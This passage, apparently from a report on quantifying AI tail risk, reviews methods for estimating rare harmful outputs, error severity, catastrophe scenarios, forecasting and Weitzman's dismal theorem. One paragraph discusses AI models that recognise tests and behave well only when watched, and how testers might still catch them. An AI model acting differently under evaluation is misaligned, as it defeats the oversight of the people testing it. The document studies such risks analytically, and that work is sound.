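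Testing different wordings of a request matters as much as repeating it. When Angell and colleagues paraphrased requests without trying to defeat the safeguards, the estimated probability of harm often changed by several powers of ten. For one request to Phi-4, the estimate was about 1 in a million with the original wording and 19% with the worst of 25 paraphrases. A precise estimate for one wording is therefore a poor guide to how the model will respond when other users word the same request differently.

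A developer who has estimated the harm probability of many queries can forecast the highest harm probability in a new set. If a share F of test queries have a harm probability below some level, the chance that at least one of n new queries exceeds it is 1 − F^n. For example, if 1% of test queries exceed the level, there is a 63% chance that at least one of 100 new queries will. Angell and colleagues tested this method on 7,725 paraphrases, and forecasts made from a random 30% closely matched the results for the other 70%.

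This task was much easier than Jones and colleagues' forecasts, partly because the second set was only 2.3 times as large as the first. If the random split was by paraphrase, as the description suggests, nearly every request also had some of its 25 versions in both sets, so the "unseen" queries contained almost no new subjects. The test shows that the estimates carry over to new wordings of familiar requests.

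The models were also small, and each exchange was one question and one answer. This form of importance sampling requires access to the model's internal values, which outside testers of commercial models rarely have. Angell and colleagues suggest extending the method to longer conversations by simulating the user, but the estimate would then depend on how realistic the simulated user was.

### Estimating a failure that nobody has found

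All these methods need a query that can produce the failure. The Alignment Research Center, which studies the theory of AI safety, wants to estimate the probability of a catastrophic output even when nobody can find an input that causes it. Its *Estimating Tail Risk in Neural Networks* proposes doing this by examining the network's internal calculations.

Suppose a catastrophe requires twenty internal features to be active together, and each is active on 1 input in 100. If the features are independent, the probability of catastrophe is (1/100)^20, or 10^(−40), which can be calculated without finding an example. But if a single hidden cause activates all twenty, the probability is 1 in 100. Wrongly assuming independence can therefore lead to an estimate that misses almost all of the risk, as it can with firms that share an AI provider. The Center acknowledges this weakness in its own method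 and gives the example of a small network that always outputs 1, for which the method would estimate the probability of that output as one half.

In *Estimating the Probabilities of Rare Outputs in Language Models*, Wu and Hilton (2024) tested ways to estimate how often small language models would choose one particular word as their next output, across a precisely defined set of inputs. Methods based on the network's internal values did better than plain sampling, but importance sampling, which searches for inputs likely to produce the word, did better still.

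The search for inputs often fails when outputs are even rarer, with probabilities between 1 in 100,000 and 1 in a billion, and it then returns an estimate of zero. Parulekar and Liu (2026), in *Estimating Rare Events in Language Models with Proper Evaluation*, avoid this by breaking the rare event into a chain of more common ones. For example, if a process must pass nine levels and has a 1 in 10 chance of passing each one it reaches, its chance of passing all nine is 1 in a billion, but each step is common enough to simulate. They simulate the network's internal values from a distribution fitted to ordinary inputs, so the result is still an extrapolation and will be wrong if the fitted distribution has the wrong tail.

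The best method depends on whether overestimates or underestimates are worse. When Parulekar and Liu penalised both about equally, their method did better than the strongest earlier one on two of three small models and about as well on the third. When they penalised underestimates much more heavily, the earlier method could do better because it tended to overestimate. That bias might suit someone checking for a catastrophic failure better than a developer who must investigate every alarm.

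The Alignment Research Center has since turned to simpler networks. Its *Competing with sampling* explains that it reorganised its research around predicting a network's outputs better than random sampling can. Its *Mechanistic estimation for wide random MLPs* describes a method that succeeded on multilayer perceptrons, a basic type of neural network. With the same computing as N sample runs, the method sometimes estimated probabilities 100 times smaller than 1/N to within 30%. N sample runs with no failures would show only that such a probability was below 3/N, a bound 300 times too high.

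The networks were untrained, with random weights, so this work does not show that the method works for language models, where it would be a major advance. Training creates patterns that the method's approximations ignore, and the Center describes the extension to trained networks as unfinished. For now, the work is evidence that the 3/n limit applies to testing a system from the outside, and that someone who can read its internals might do better.

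### Severity in 21 models

A failure rate counts every failure equally. In the preprint *ERRORQUAKE*, Wang (2026), an independent researcher, instead measured how serious models' factual errors are. Wang put 10,000 questions to 21 open-weight models, and other language models scored each answer from 0 (correct) to 4 (a confident invention) in half-point steps. Wang then fitted five distributions to each model's error scores.

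| Best-fitting distribution | Number of models |
|---|---|
| Stretched exponential | 13 |
| Power law with a cutoff | 4 |
| Exponential | 4 |
| Pure power law | 0 |
| Lognormal | 0 |

These ratings don't rule out a fat tail in the harm from model errors. The scale has only eight values above zero and stops at 4, so it can't show a tail beyond that point, as Wang acknowledges. The ratings also measure how wrong an answer is, but the loss depends on what someone does with the answer. An invented court ruling might waste a student's afternoon or make a company lose its case.

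The conversion from ratings to losses matters as much here as it did for the AI incident ratings. Wang summarises each model's tail by a slope b, a measure borrowed from earthquake research. Each extra point of severity divides the number of errors by 10^b, and b ranges from about 0.6 to 1.25 across the 21 models. If each extra point meant ten times the loss, α would equal b, but if each point only doubled the loss, α would lie between 2.0 and 4.2.

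Comparisons of b between models are fragile too. In Wang's main example, DeepSeek-V3.2 and Ministral-14B have the same error rate but very different slopes. In the results from the model judges, the fit starts at a rating of 0.5 for DeepSeek-V3.2 and 2.5 for Ministral-14B, so DeepSeek's slope describes nearly all its errors and Ministral's only the worst. Wang also found that larger models seem to have fatter tails when the starting rating varies between models, but thinner ones when it is fixed at 1.5. Merging the nine ratings into five almost destroys the ranking of models by b.

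The study's most useful result for risk estimation is that forecasts based on easy questions usually underestimated how many severe errors models would make on hard ones. Wang fitted each model's errors on easy questions and used the fit to predict how many errors rated 3 or higher the model would make on hard questions. The prediction was too low by more than a factor of 1.5 for 17 of the 21 models and too high by that much for none. The average slope, and so the shape of the tail, was almost the same for easy and hard questions, but hard questions produced more errors at every level of severity. Breaches followed a similar pattern, since their sizes stayed stable while their number rose.

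### From a failure rate to a risk

Testing can estimate how often a model shows a specified behaviour under a known set of queries, sometimes down to rates well below those plain sampling can measure. But the insurer needs to know how often the behaviour will occur in use. Littlewood and Strigini warned that test cases must be statistically representative of use, and that a program's reliability in one environment can't be calculated from its reliability in another.

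A small change in how a model is used can invalidate an estimate of its failure rate. Suppose tests show a failure rate of 1 in a million queries. If customers then find a new use that makes up 0.1% of queries, and the model fails on 1 in 1,000 of those, the overall rate doubles. Jones and colleagues did not test their method under such changes. They suggest updating the forecasts from real queries after release, which would catch gradual changes but might catch a sudden one too late.

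An ordinary user's risk depends on the average elicitation probability, but attackers change their queries on purpose, and one who finds the worst query can reuse it and share it with others. Jones and colleagues' forecast of the worst query is therefore more relevant to attacks than an average rate. Their simulated attackers did not learn from the model's answers, so the forecast may be too low for real attackers who do.

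A model that can recognise tests is even harder to assess, because its behaviour in tests may differ from its behaviour in use. A billion clean runs would show only that it behaves well when it detects a test. The Alignment Research Center hopes to catch such a model when it mistakes a test for real use, as even a very good detector of tests sometimes will. Estimating the probability that the model misbehaves in a test, even if that is one in a trillion, could then distinguish it from a harmless model. The Center accepts that this would fail if the model misbehaved only after a particular event that the testers could not anticipate or imitate.

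Knowing a model's exact failure rate would still leave the size of the losses unknown. Suppose a developer knows that its model will fail exactly 1,000 times next year, and that each failure will cost at least $1,000. If the losses follow a Pareto distribution with α = 1.5, the largest has an even chance of exceeding about $130,000. At α = 0.7, that figure is about $33 million. The difference depends on what the model has access to and how quickly someone stops the damage, and a test of the model's answers doesn't measure either.

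## AI catastrophe estimates made without loss data

There are no recorded losses from an AI catastrophe yet, so people who estimate the risk base its severity on invented scenarios, expert judgement, another industry's records, past wars or the opinions of forecasters. Each method assigns a probability to losses larger than any so far, and that probability depends on an assumption someone chose.

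### From a story to an expected loss

The US Treasury already asks insurers to estimate what they would lose in disasters that have never happened. In one exercise for its terrorism insurance programme, the scenario was a car bomb that spread radioactive caesium over central Atlanta. The instructions specified the street corner, the amount of explosive and the wind direction.

Carpenter, Ezell and colleagues (2025), in *Dark Speculation*, propose regular exercises of this kind for AI. Each round has four main steps:

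1. An agency writes a detailed story in which a chain of events involving AI ends in catastrophe.
2. Underwriters, the insurance specialists who price risks, estimate how often such an event would occur and how much it would cost.
3. The agency multiplies the frequency by the cost and adds the result to the expected loss from kinds of event that have already occurred.
4. It publishes the story and the new total, then commissions another story.

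In the formal model, catastrophes of type k occur at random at a rate of λₖ per year and cause an average loss of ξₖ. The expected annual loss is therefore the sum of λₖ·ξₖ over all types that someone has observed or imagined.

Suppose three stories have gone through this process. Underwriters expect a $1 billion loss once in 20 years, a $10 billion loss once in 200 years and a $100 billion loss once in 4,000 years, so the expected loss is $125 million a year. Adding a fourth story, about a $1 trillion loss they expect once in 10,000 years, raises that by 80%, to $225 million. Before anyone wrote the fourth story, the estimated chance of a trillion-dollar loss was zero. The estimated tail therefore ends at the largest loss in any story so far, and the underwriters' estimates of frequency determine its shape.

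Those frequencies are the hardest part to estimate. The Treasury exercise asked insurers mainly for losses, so it gives little practice in estimating frequency. A scenario specified down to the date and street corner has almost no chance of happening, so underwriters have to price a class of similar events, and their estimate depends on how broadly they define the class.

Carpenter and colleagues also exclude the fattest tails, because they assume that losses have a finite mean and a moment-generating function, a formula from which one can derive every moment. No power law has such a function, because its higher moments are infinite. They add that other researchers have applied similar models to very extreme losses, but Carpenter and colleagues measure precision using the variance, which can be infinite for such losses.

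Carpenter and colleagues argue that an analyst who doesn't commission stories will underestimate the risk. If she has probability π of thinking of a given catastrophe on her own, her estimate omits (1 − π)·λ·ξ of expected loss on average. But this formula measures her error against the underwriters' estimate, not against the true risk. If the underwriters put the frequency ten times too high, her lower figure would still be counted as the error. Carpenter and colleagues assume that underwriting errors average out to zero, and they acknowledge that the estimates can't be checked against reality until a catastrophe occurs.

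Their safeguard against exaggeration is to keep the writers separate from the underwriters, who can then assign a very low frequency to a vivid story. This seems sensible, but their proof that it helps assumes that underwriters judge frequency more accurately for larger imagined disasters. The opposite is at least as plausible, since underwriters have the least experience with the largest disasters.

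### A borrowed distribution with a new tail

Perrier (2025), in *Statistical Scenario Modelling and Lookalike Distributions for Multi-Variate AI Risk*, starts from a distribution that engineers already use for a similar process without AI. One example is a warehouse that replaces its manual system for picking goods with AI-driven robots. Manual picking takes 10 time units on average and follows a gamma distribution, which has a thin right tail. In 98% of cases, the robots' times follow a gamma distribution with a mean of 8. In the other 2%, something goes badly wrong and the time comes from a fat-tailed Pareto distribution. Perrier suggests that experts use their judgement to choose both the 2% and the fatness of the tail until data are available.

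The table reruns this mixture with two exponents that an expert might choose. In both cases, a failure takes at least 20 time units.

| Picking time | Manual | Robots, α = 3 | Robots, α = 1.2 |
|---|---|---|---|
| Mean | 10 | 8.4 | 10.2 |
| Level that 1 pick in 20 exceeds | 18 | 14 | 14 |
| Level that 1 pick in 10,000 exceeds | 36 | 117 | 1,650 |
| Chance of exceeding 2,000 | practically zero | 1 in 50 million | 1 in 13,000 |

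On average, the robots are faster than the manual system at α = 3 but slower at α = 1.2. The level that 1 pick in 20 exceeds is the same in both cases, because the Pareto tail starts beyond it. A manager who looked only at that level would prefer the robots in both cases, even though the chance of a delay above 2,000 is about 4,000 times higher at α = 1.2.

Perrier simulates a whole supply chain in which AI also forecasts demand and delivers the goods. In one version, full automation lowers the threshold for the worst 5% of runs from 42.8 to 30.6, but raises the average of those runs from 50.5 to 63.1. Perrier presents these figures as hypothetical. They can't be evidence that AI makes extreme failures worse, because the simulation assumes it does.

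A distribution known for its fat tail may also fail to produce the large errors the modeller wants. For the AI demand forecasts, Perrier gives ordinary errors a standard deviation of 10 percentage points and draws "extreme" errors from a lognormal distribution with a mean of only 3.7. Ordinary errors exceed 20 points 4.6% of the time, while "extreme" errors do so only 0.6% of the time. The lognormal is more likely to exceed a threshold only when that threshold is far above 20 points.

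In a warehouse, data would soon correct an expert's bad guess about the tail exponent α. About 1,500 picks would include 30 failures. If the expert guessed 3 and α were really 1.2, the 95% interval from those failures would run from about 0.8 to 1.6, which excludes the guess. The method is much weaker for a catastrophe that happens once in a century, because the expert's first guess would remain the estimate for as long as anyone needed it.

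### How quantitative AI risk models treat severity

According to *Open Problems in AI Risk Modeling* (2026), a workshop report, only a small number of publications provide methods for modelling AI risk. Several come from the research organisation SaferAI. Murray, Barrett and colleagues (2025), in *A Methodology for Quantitative AI Risk Modeling*, describe the general method, and Murray, Quarks and colleagues (2025), in *Toward Quantitative Modeling of Cybersecurity Risks Due to AI Misuse*, apply it to nine kinds of cyberattack. For each kind,

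expected annual damage = attackers × attempts per attacker per year × chance of success × damage per success.

The modellers first estimate these four factors for a world without useful AI, using past attacks and crime statistics. They then ask experts how each factor would change if attackers had an AI system that could solve a particular task from a hacking benchmark. Each expert gives a best guess, the lowest and highest plausible values, and their confidence that the true value lies between those two. The modellers fit a probability distribution to each set of answers, then many times over draw a random value for each factor and multiply the values together.

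The severity estimate is an expert's opinion about the damage from a successful attack. Murray and colleagues state that the experts' ranges describe uncertainty about each factor, not its natural variation. So the final distribution shows how unsure the experts are about the expected annual damage, but not how much the damage would vary from year to year.

If every expert were certain of the insurer's loss frequency and average loss, the simulation would return her expected annual loss of $6 million every time. Yet at α = 1.5 she would still have a 1 in 230 chance each year of a single loss above $60 million. Murray and colleagues want their method to support claims about the probability that annual damage exceeds a stated amount. To estimate that probability, the model would also need a distribution for how damage varies from one attack to another, and the estimate would depend on the tail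 of that distribution.

The two reports contain some evidence about how well experts can estimate severity. Nine cybersecurity experts worked through one of the nine models, a ransomware attack on small and medium-sized firms. They disagreed far more about quantities, such as the number of attackers and the damage, than about probabilities, and their disagreement grew as the AI system they were asked about became more capable. To cover more scenarios, the modellers also had a language model, Claude Sonnet 4.5, play five experts. These simulated experts gave a lower total risk than the human experts and expressed less uncertainty. Nobody knows which group was closer to the truth, and the simulated experts' narrower ranges are no reason to prefer their estimates.

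The choice of scenarios also affects the tail. Murray and colleagues count 560 combinations of attacker, target and method in their example. They keep mainly those that have been common in the past, remove unusual or unrealistic ones, and add a few novel attacks for variety. This is a reasonable way to cover most ordinary damage. But if the tail is fat, a rare combination could account for much of the expected loss, and removing it leaves that loss out of the estimate.

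Murray and colleagues also describe models by other researchers. Wisakanto and colleagues sort harms into levels from marginal to globally catastrophic and give each a likelihood band that spans orders of magnitude. Halstead and Righetti specify the severity in the question. They ask, for example, how much the risk of an epidemic caused by a lone terrorist would rise if AI enabled more science students to make a dangerous pathogen. Both approaches avoid false precision about severity, but an analyst who wants the expected number of deaths still has to assume a tail distribution for deaths.

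### A war exponent applied to extinction

Extrapolation from other catastrophes does supply a tail, as an exchange on the Effective Altruism Forum, a discussion site, illustrates. One participant gave a 20% chance of superintelligent AI within ten years and a 30% chance that AI would cause human extinction. A critic multiplied these to get a 6% chance of extinction within the decade, then tested that figure against the statistics of war:

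1. Deaths in war follow a power law with an exponent of 1.60.
2. A death toll ten times as large is therefore 10^(−1.60), or 2.5%, as likely.
3. Extinction is ten times as large as the loss of 10% of humanity.
4. A 6% chance of extinction thus implies a chance of 0.06/0.025, or 239%, of losing at least 10%.

Since no probability can exceed 100%, the critic concluded that 6% was far too high.

The division is correct, but it uses the wrong exponent. The critic's 1.60 is an average of published estimates, which range from 1.35 to 1.74. *How bad could a war get*, a post on the same forum, collects them from six papers and a book. Like most papers on conflict, the post gives exponents of the probability density, which are one higher than the tail exponent α.

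With α = 0.60, a death toll ten times larger is 25% as likely, so a 6% chance of extinction implies about a 24% chance of losing at least 10% of humanity. Over the range of published estimates, the implied chance runs from 13% to 33%.

The post's own figures confirm the correction. It reports the political scientist Bear Braumoeller's estimates that a war has a 1 in 200 chance of being twice as bad as the Second World War and a 3 in 10,000 chance of killing 8 billion people. Measured in battle deaths, the second toll is about 240 times the first, so the two probabilities imply an α of about 0.5. An α of 1.60 would make the second probability roughly 400 times smaller.

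The critic also makes a smaller error by treating 2.39 as a probability. Multiplying a high probability to cover more cases gives the expected number of events, which can exceed one. If AI caused 2.39 such disasters per decade on average, the chance of at least one would be 91%. So even the wrong exponent gives a probability that is implausibly high but not impossible.

The corrected argument still has some force. The first participant put the chance of an AI catastrophe that killed 10% of the population at about 1 in 1,000. But under the war exponent, a 24% chance of losing at least 10% and a 6% chance of extinction leave an 18% chance of a disaster in between. Which estimate is more plausible depends on whether one power law covers both kinds of event.

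The first participant's main reply was that the number of smaller disasters has no bearing on the chance of extinction, because a superintelligent AI would either kill everyone or kill nobody, so extinction would come from a separate process. Similarly, in the cascade model in the section on mechanisms, the power law for moderate cascades misses a second peak near the size of the whole system. Nobody has shown that AI would behave this way. But a power law fitted to wars can't rule it out, because soldiers on both sides usually have reasons to stop fighting long before everyone is dead, and an AI system might not.

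If extinction would have a different cause from smaller disasters, records of those disasters can neither support nor refute a 6% estimate of its probability. The estimate then rests entirely on arguments about superintelligent AI.

The critic objected that a power law should exaggerate the risk of extinction, because it makes a rise from 8 billion to 16 billion deaths as likely as one from 4 billion to 8 billion, although only the second can happen. This is right about tolls larger than the population, but it doesn't settle how many disasters would kill everyone, which depends on whether anything stops them earlier. In a separate analysis of annual war deaths on the same forum, a Pareto tail gave a risk of extinction of 1 in 8,200 and a generalized Pareto tail gave exactly zero, even though the two curves explained 99.7% and 99.8% of the variation in the data, respectively.

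The first participant's other reply concerned confidence in the model. The critic had fitted a power law to forecasts of small AI disasters and obtained a 0.004% chance of extinction from an AI malfunction before 2100. Someone who is 99% sure of that model, but puts the chance at 30% if it is wrong, would have an overall estimate of 0.3%. That is about 75 times the model's figure, and nearly all of it comes from the 1% chance that the model is wrong.

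Uncertainty about the exponent has a similar effect, even if the power law is correct. Suppose a disaster has already killed 1% of humanity. At α = 0.6, it has a 6.3% chance of killing everyone. If α is equally likely to be 0.4 or 0.8, the average chance is 9.2%, because the fatter tail raises the chance more than the thinner tail lowers it.

### Why skill at rare events is hard to score

Forecasters can estimate the probability of an AI catastrophe by judgement, without an explicit model, and the tail exponent can be calculated from their answers. Users of Metaculus, a forecasting site, at one time gave a 50% chance that an AI catastrophe which killed at least 10% of humanity would kill at least 95%. This implies α = 0.31 between those two levels, a fatter tail than the one for wars. The middle half of individual answers ran from 15% to 87.5%, or from α = 0.84 to α = 0.06. Forecasters who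 gave the highest figures apparently expect a separate process that rarely stops partway.

Comparing past forecasts with outcomes, the usual way to judge which forecasters to trust, works badly for rare events. Suppose one forecaster gives a 1% chance to each of 100 independent events, and another gives 0.1%. The chance that none of the events occurs is 37% if the first forecaster is right and 90% if the second is. A record with no events therefore favours the lower forecast by only about 2.5 to 1.

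The Brier score, the usual scoring rule for forecasts, hardly penalises understating a small probability. It squares the difference between the forecast and the outcome, which counts as 1 if the event happens and 0 if it doesn't. If the true chance is 1%, a forecaster who answers 0.1% scores on average about 0.00008 points worse per question than one who answers 1%. Giving a fair coin a 51% chance of heads instead of 50% worsens the average score more, by 0.0001 points. A forecaster could understate every rare risk tenfold and still have an excellent score.

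A logarithmic score, which depends on the logarithm of the probability given to the actual outcome, is more sensitive. Even so, reaching odds of 20 to 1 in favour of the 1% forecaster would take about 210 questions on average if she were right, and reaching the same odds in favour of the 0.1% forecaster would take about 440 if he were right. The events would have to be independent and equally likely, and the scorer would have to wait for the outcomes. Human extinction could provide at most one such question, and nobody would be left to score the forecasts if it happened. On a prediction market, a trader who bets on extinction can never collect the winnings, which pushes the price down for a reason unrelated to the risk.

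In *AI Existential Risk Probabilities Are Too Unreliable to Inform Policy* (2024), the computer scientists Arvind Narayanan and Sayash Kapoor write that a probability can rest on the record of similar events, a well-tested theory or personal judgement. They argue that extinction from AI has no suitable record or theory, which leaves only judgement. They also argue that nobody can measure a forecaster's skill at judging unique or rare events. In their view, success at predicting elections doesn't show that someone can tell a 1% risk of extinction from a much smaller one. They conclude that governments should not base policy on these estimates.

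The blogger Scott Alexander, in *In Continued Defense of Non-Frequentist Probabilities* (2024), argues that a probability can convey useful information about a one-off event, and that some people have forecast many such events well. Researchers have also looked for ways to judge forecasts before the outcome is known. The Forecasting Research Institute's *Conditional Trees* (2024) breaks a question about the distant future into questions that can be answered within a few years and whose answers would change the forecast. In *Reciprocal Scoring* (2021), Karger, Monrad, Mellers and Tetlock reward forecasters for predicting another skilled group's estimates.

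These methods make forecasts less arbitrary. Questions that resolve sooner can show which forecasters understand the pace of AI progress, but estimating the chance that a capable AI system leads to extinction still requires judgement. Reciprocal scoring measures agreement, and two skilled groups may make the same error. Narayanan and Kapoor are therefore right that nobody can demonstrate skill at telling a 1% risk of extinction from a 0.1% risk. That doesn't make the lower figure the safer guess, because it lacks evidence too.

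### When the model itself may be wrong

A careful safety analysis sometimes arrives at a probability far smaller than the chance that the analysis contains a mistake. Toby Ord, Rafaela Hillerbrand and Anders Sandberg address this problem in *Probing the Improbable* (2010). Let X be the catastrophe and A the event that the argument for its low probability is sound. Then

P(X) = P(X|A)·P(A) + P(X|not A)·P(not A).

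An analyst who reports only P(X|A) leaves out the formula's second term, which covers the case where her argument is unsound. Suppose she calculates a 1 in a million chance per year that an AI system causes a disaster. She thinks there is a 1% chance that her argument is unsound, in which case the chance of disaster would be 1 in 1,000. The first term is then about 1 in a million and the second is 1 in 100,000. The total is about 11 times the figure she calculated, and about 91% of it comes from the second term.

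Even if a more precise calculation lowered her figure to 1 in a billion, the total probability would still be about 1 in 100,000. To reduce the total, she needs to lower the chance that her argument is wrong, for example by finding a second argument that doesn't share the first one's assumptions.

Ord and colleagues developed this reasoning to assess the safety of the Large Hadron Collider, a particle accelerator that some people feared might destroy the Earth. They distinguish errors in the underlying theory, in the model built from it and in the calculation. Theoretical errors can be serious. For example, a hydrogen bomb that the United States tested in 1954 released about two and a half times the expected energy because its designers had wrongly assumed that one form of lithium would not contribute to the explosion.

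The choice between tails works the same way. Suppose the insurer is 95% sure of an exponential tail, which makes a billion-dollar loss practically impossible, and gives 5% to the Pareto tail, which puts the chance at 1 in 32,000. Her estimate is then 1 in 640,000, and almost all of it comes from the Pareto tail, which she thinks is probably wrong.

The formula is more useful as a warning than as a way to obtain a number, because nobody has data on the chance of catastrophe when an argument fails. In the AI system example, raising that chance from 1 in 1,000 to 1 in 10 would raise the total to 1 in 1,000, and lowering it to 1 in a million would return the total to 1 in a million. A flawed safety argument also isn't evidence of danger, because it only returns the analyst to what she had reason to believe before she heard it, and for most imagined disasters that was already a very low probability.

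### Comparing risks and finding weak points

Murray and colleagues advise against using their exact numbers for decisions and put more weight on comparisons within and between their models. Comparisons can be correct even when the estimates have large errors. For example, if experts overestimate the damage from every kind of attack by a factor of five, the ranking of attacks by damage stays the same.

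But a ranking by expected loss can differ from a ranking by the chance of an extreme loss, as these two invented risks show.

| | Ordinary fraud | Self-copying attack |
|---|---|---|
| Losses above $1 million per year | 10 | 1 |
| α | 2.5 | 1.2 |
| Expected annual loss | $17 million | $6 million |
| Annual chance of a loss above $1 billion | 1 in 3.2 million | 1 in 4,000 |

Fraud has the highest expected loss, but the self-copying attack is about 800 times as likely to cost more than $1 billion. Analysts who rank scenarios should therefore state which quantity they used and check whether the ranking changes when they vary each exponent.

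Writing an estimate as separate factors also lets other people find mistakes in it. Murray and colleagues tested this with a cybersecurity expert who reviewed twelve probabilities in one of their models. They had secretly falsified three of the figures and the reasons for them, and the expert objected to all three. The result is encouraging, but the test involved only one person and no estimates of damage, where errors are probably harder to notice. In the war argument, too, anyone could check the exponent once the critic had written out the calculation.

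A model can also show where better information would help most. Suppose an analyst knows the number of attackers and the number of attempts to within a factor of 2 each, the chance of success to within a factor of 1.5, and the average damage per attack to within a factor of 10. If the errors are independent and roughly lognormal, she knows the expected annual damage to within a factor of about 13. Learning the first three inputs exactly would only reduce that factor to 10, while learning the average damage to within a factor of 2 would reduce it to 3.6. She would therefore gain more from asking ransomware victims what the attacks cost them than from commissioning another benchmark of hacking skill.

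## Decisions when the tail cannot be estimated

Better data on AI losses will take years to collect, but the insurer has to set premiums and limits now. If she uses her best estimate of α, errors in the two directions will not cancel out when she calculates the probability of an extreme loss.

### Averaging over an uncertain exponent

The thirty exceedances discussed earlier gave an α of 1.5, with a 95% interval from 0.96 to 2.04. Suppose the analyst gives each end of that interval a 50% chance of being right. Her average α is still 1.5, but her average probability of an extreme loss is higher than the probability at an α of 1.5.

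| Level | Probability at α = 1.5 | Average over the two ends | Ratio |
|---|---|---|---|
| 10u | 1 in 32 | 1 in 17 | 1.9 |
| 100u | 1 in 1,000 | 1 in 170 | 6 |
| 1,000u | 1 in 32,000 | 1 in 1,550 | 20 |

At 1,000 times the threshold, the lower exponent multiplies the probability by 41 and the higher one divides it by 41. The average of 41 and 1/41 is about 20. In general, if the exponent is equally likely to be δ above or δ below the estimate, the ratio is

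½·[(x/u)^δ + (x/u)^(−δ)],

which is always above 1 and grows with the distance from the threshold. Mathematicians call the probability a convex function of α, because its graph curves upward.

Even when tails are thin, uncertainty about a parameter can greatly change the probability of an extreme event. In a technical appendix, *Where Most Economic Models Fragilize and Blow People Up*, Taleb considers a normal distribution with a standard deviation of 1.5, where the chance of exceeding 6 is 1 in 32,000. If the standard deviation is instead equally likely to be 1.2 or 1.8, the average chance is 1 in 4,700. Taleb concludes that nobody can compute small probabilities, even with the right model.

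That conclusion is too strong, because the analyst can compute an average once she has chosen the weights. Putting all the weight on the two ends also exaggerates the effect, since the thirty losses make exponents near 1.5 much more likely. A standard Bayesian calculation weights each α by how well it explains the losses. If she starts with no preference for any scale of α, the chance of exceeding x is

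(1 + ln(x/u)/S)^(−30),

where S is the sum of the logarithms in Hill's formula, here 20. At 1,000 times the threshold this gives 1 in 7,300, about four times the probability at α = 1.5.

The correction often doesn't matter. At twice the threshold, even the two-ends average is only 7% above the probability for a tail exponent of 1.5. With 860 exceedances, the Bayesian correction at 1,000 times the threshold is about 6%. Under the insurer's exponential tail, a billion-dollar loss is so improbable that even a millionfold correction would not matter. Nor does the correction matter if she would make the same decision at a probability of 1 in 32,000 as at 1 in 1,550.

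The average loss is a harder problem because the Bayesian calculation leaves about a 2% chance that α is below 1. The mean is infinite in that range, which makes the expected loss infinite. More data would shrink that chance but never eliminate it.

### Weitzman's dismal theorem

The economist Martin Weitzman found the same difficulty in the economics of climate change. Weitzman (2009), in *On Modeling and Interpreting the Economics of Catastrophic Climate Change*, asked how much people should give up today to provide one more unit of consumption in a future that might include a catastrophe. Leaving out the discount for time, his argument runs as follows:

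1. Set present consumption at 1 and call future consumption C. An extra unit in the future is worth C^(−η), where η measures aversion to risk. At η = 2, a unit is worth four times as much to people whose consumption has halved.
2. Write Y for ln C. The expected value of the extra unit is then the average of e^(−ηY).
3. If Y follows a normal distribution with a known mean μ and standard deviation s, that average is e^(−ημ + η²s²/2), which is finite.
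4. Now suppose people have to learn s from n observations. Averaging over the possible values of s turns the normal distribution into a Student's t. For very negative y, its density falls only as |y|^(−(n+k)), where k represents what people knew beforehand.
5. As y falls, e^(−ηy) grows exponentially while the density shrinks as a power. Their product eventually grows without limit, so the expected value is infinite for any finite n.

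Weitzman called this the dismal theorem and proved it for many distributions besides the normal. The insurer's Bayesian formula has a similar structure, because it is a power of the logarithm of the loss and so falls more slowly than any power of the loss.

The infinity comes from outcomes in which consumption almost disappears. With n + k = 30 and η = 2, the product in the last step shrinks until |y| is about 15 and grows only beyond that. When |y| is 15, consumption is about one three-millionth of today's, so a person who now lives on $30 a day would have about a thousandth of a cent a day.

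Weitzman therefore set a minimum level of consumption, below which people die. He derived it from λ, which measures how much consumption people would give up to reduce the risk of death. At λ = 100, roughly in line with studies of individuals, a person would give up about 1% of consumption to avoid a 1 in 10,000 chance of dying. Weitzman thought λ should presumably be much larger for the end of civilisation.

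With η = 2, the floor is 1/(1 + λ), and the share of consumption worth giving up to remove a probability p of catastrophe is λp/(1 + λp).

| λ | Floor on consumption | Share worth giving up, p = 1 in 200 | Share worth giving up, p = 1 in a million |
|---|---|---|---|
| 100 | 1% of today's | 33% | 0.01% |
| 1,000 | 0.1% | 83% | 0.1% |
| 10,000 | 0.01% | 98% | 1% |

The 83% example is Weitzman's. Every answer in the table is finite, but each depends heavily on λ, which nobody knows to within a factor of ten. Weitzman thought this dependence was the real problem and the infinity was a symptom of it.

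He mentioned AI only in passing, listing "runaway computer systems" among about half a dozen dangers whose worst outcomes might be comparable to those of climate change. He thought climate change was more worrying than the others but admitted that this might be little more than intuition. He gave reasons only for ranking it above genetically modified crops and asteroids.

### How economists replied

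William Nordhaus objected to Weitzman's original assumption that the value of an extra unit of consumption rises without limit as consumption approaches zero. In *Economic Policy in the Face of Severe Tail Events* (2010), he imagines an asteroid that people could deflect for $10 trillion. Under Weitzman's assumption, they should pay even if the chance of a collision were 1 in 10^1,000,000, but real societies accept tiny risks of disaster when removing them would be ruinously expensive. Robert Pindyck, who contributed to a 2011 symposium on the subject, also argued for limiting the value of an extra unit, which makes its expected value finite even under a fat tail.

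Nordhaus also shows that a fat tail alone doesn't make the expected loss infinite. Suppose the chance that consumption falls below c shrinks in proportion to c^a. Expected utility is then finite exactly when a is greater than η − 1. His two examples correspond to a = 2.5 with η = 2.5, where expected utility is finite, and a = 2 with η = 3.5, where it isn't.

Nordhaus also objects that the theorem includes no policy. If nothing can prevent the very worst outcomes, they are equally bad under every policy and can't help anyone choose between policies. He suggests a practical check, which he illustrates with building rules near an earthquake fault. Planners might first prepare for the once-in-100-years earthquake and find that houses should stand 100 metres from the fault. They then repeat the analysis for much rarer earthquakes. If the answer stays near 100 metres, they can ignore the rest of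 the tail. If it keeps growing, to 200 metres, 400 metres and beyond, there is no best policy. After examining historical collapses in consumption, Nordhaus concluded that nobody had yet found a real case in which the answer keeps growing.

Millner (2013), in *On Welfare Frameworks and Catastrophic Climate Risks*, accepts the objection to the utility function but not the one about policy. If people could move resources safely into the future, the best amount to move would be finite. But spending on climate policy only changes the odds, and then the infinity can return. In Millner's model, the probability density of warming T falls as T^(−g), and damage reduces consumption in proportion to T^(−γ). The expected benefit of further spending is finite only if

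g > 1 + γ(η − 1).

With g = 2 and γ = 2, both taken from published climate models, the expected loss is finite only if η is below 1.5, and Weitzman used 2. A policy could make the expected loss finite by raising g, which thins the tail. Halving the frequency of disasters would not, because half of an infinite loss is still infinite.

Other utility functions avoid the infinity, but Millner points out that choosing one is partly an ethical decision about how bad a catastrophe would be for society. Surveys of individuals may not settle the choice, since he shows that even if each person puts a limit on how bad any outcome can be, a total over everyone may have no limit, and the few most risk-averse people can dominate that total. A catastrophe also changes how many people exist, so the choice depends on how one values lives that would otherwise have existed.

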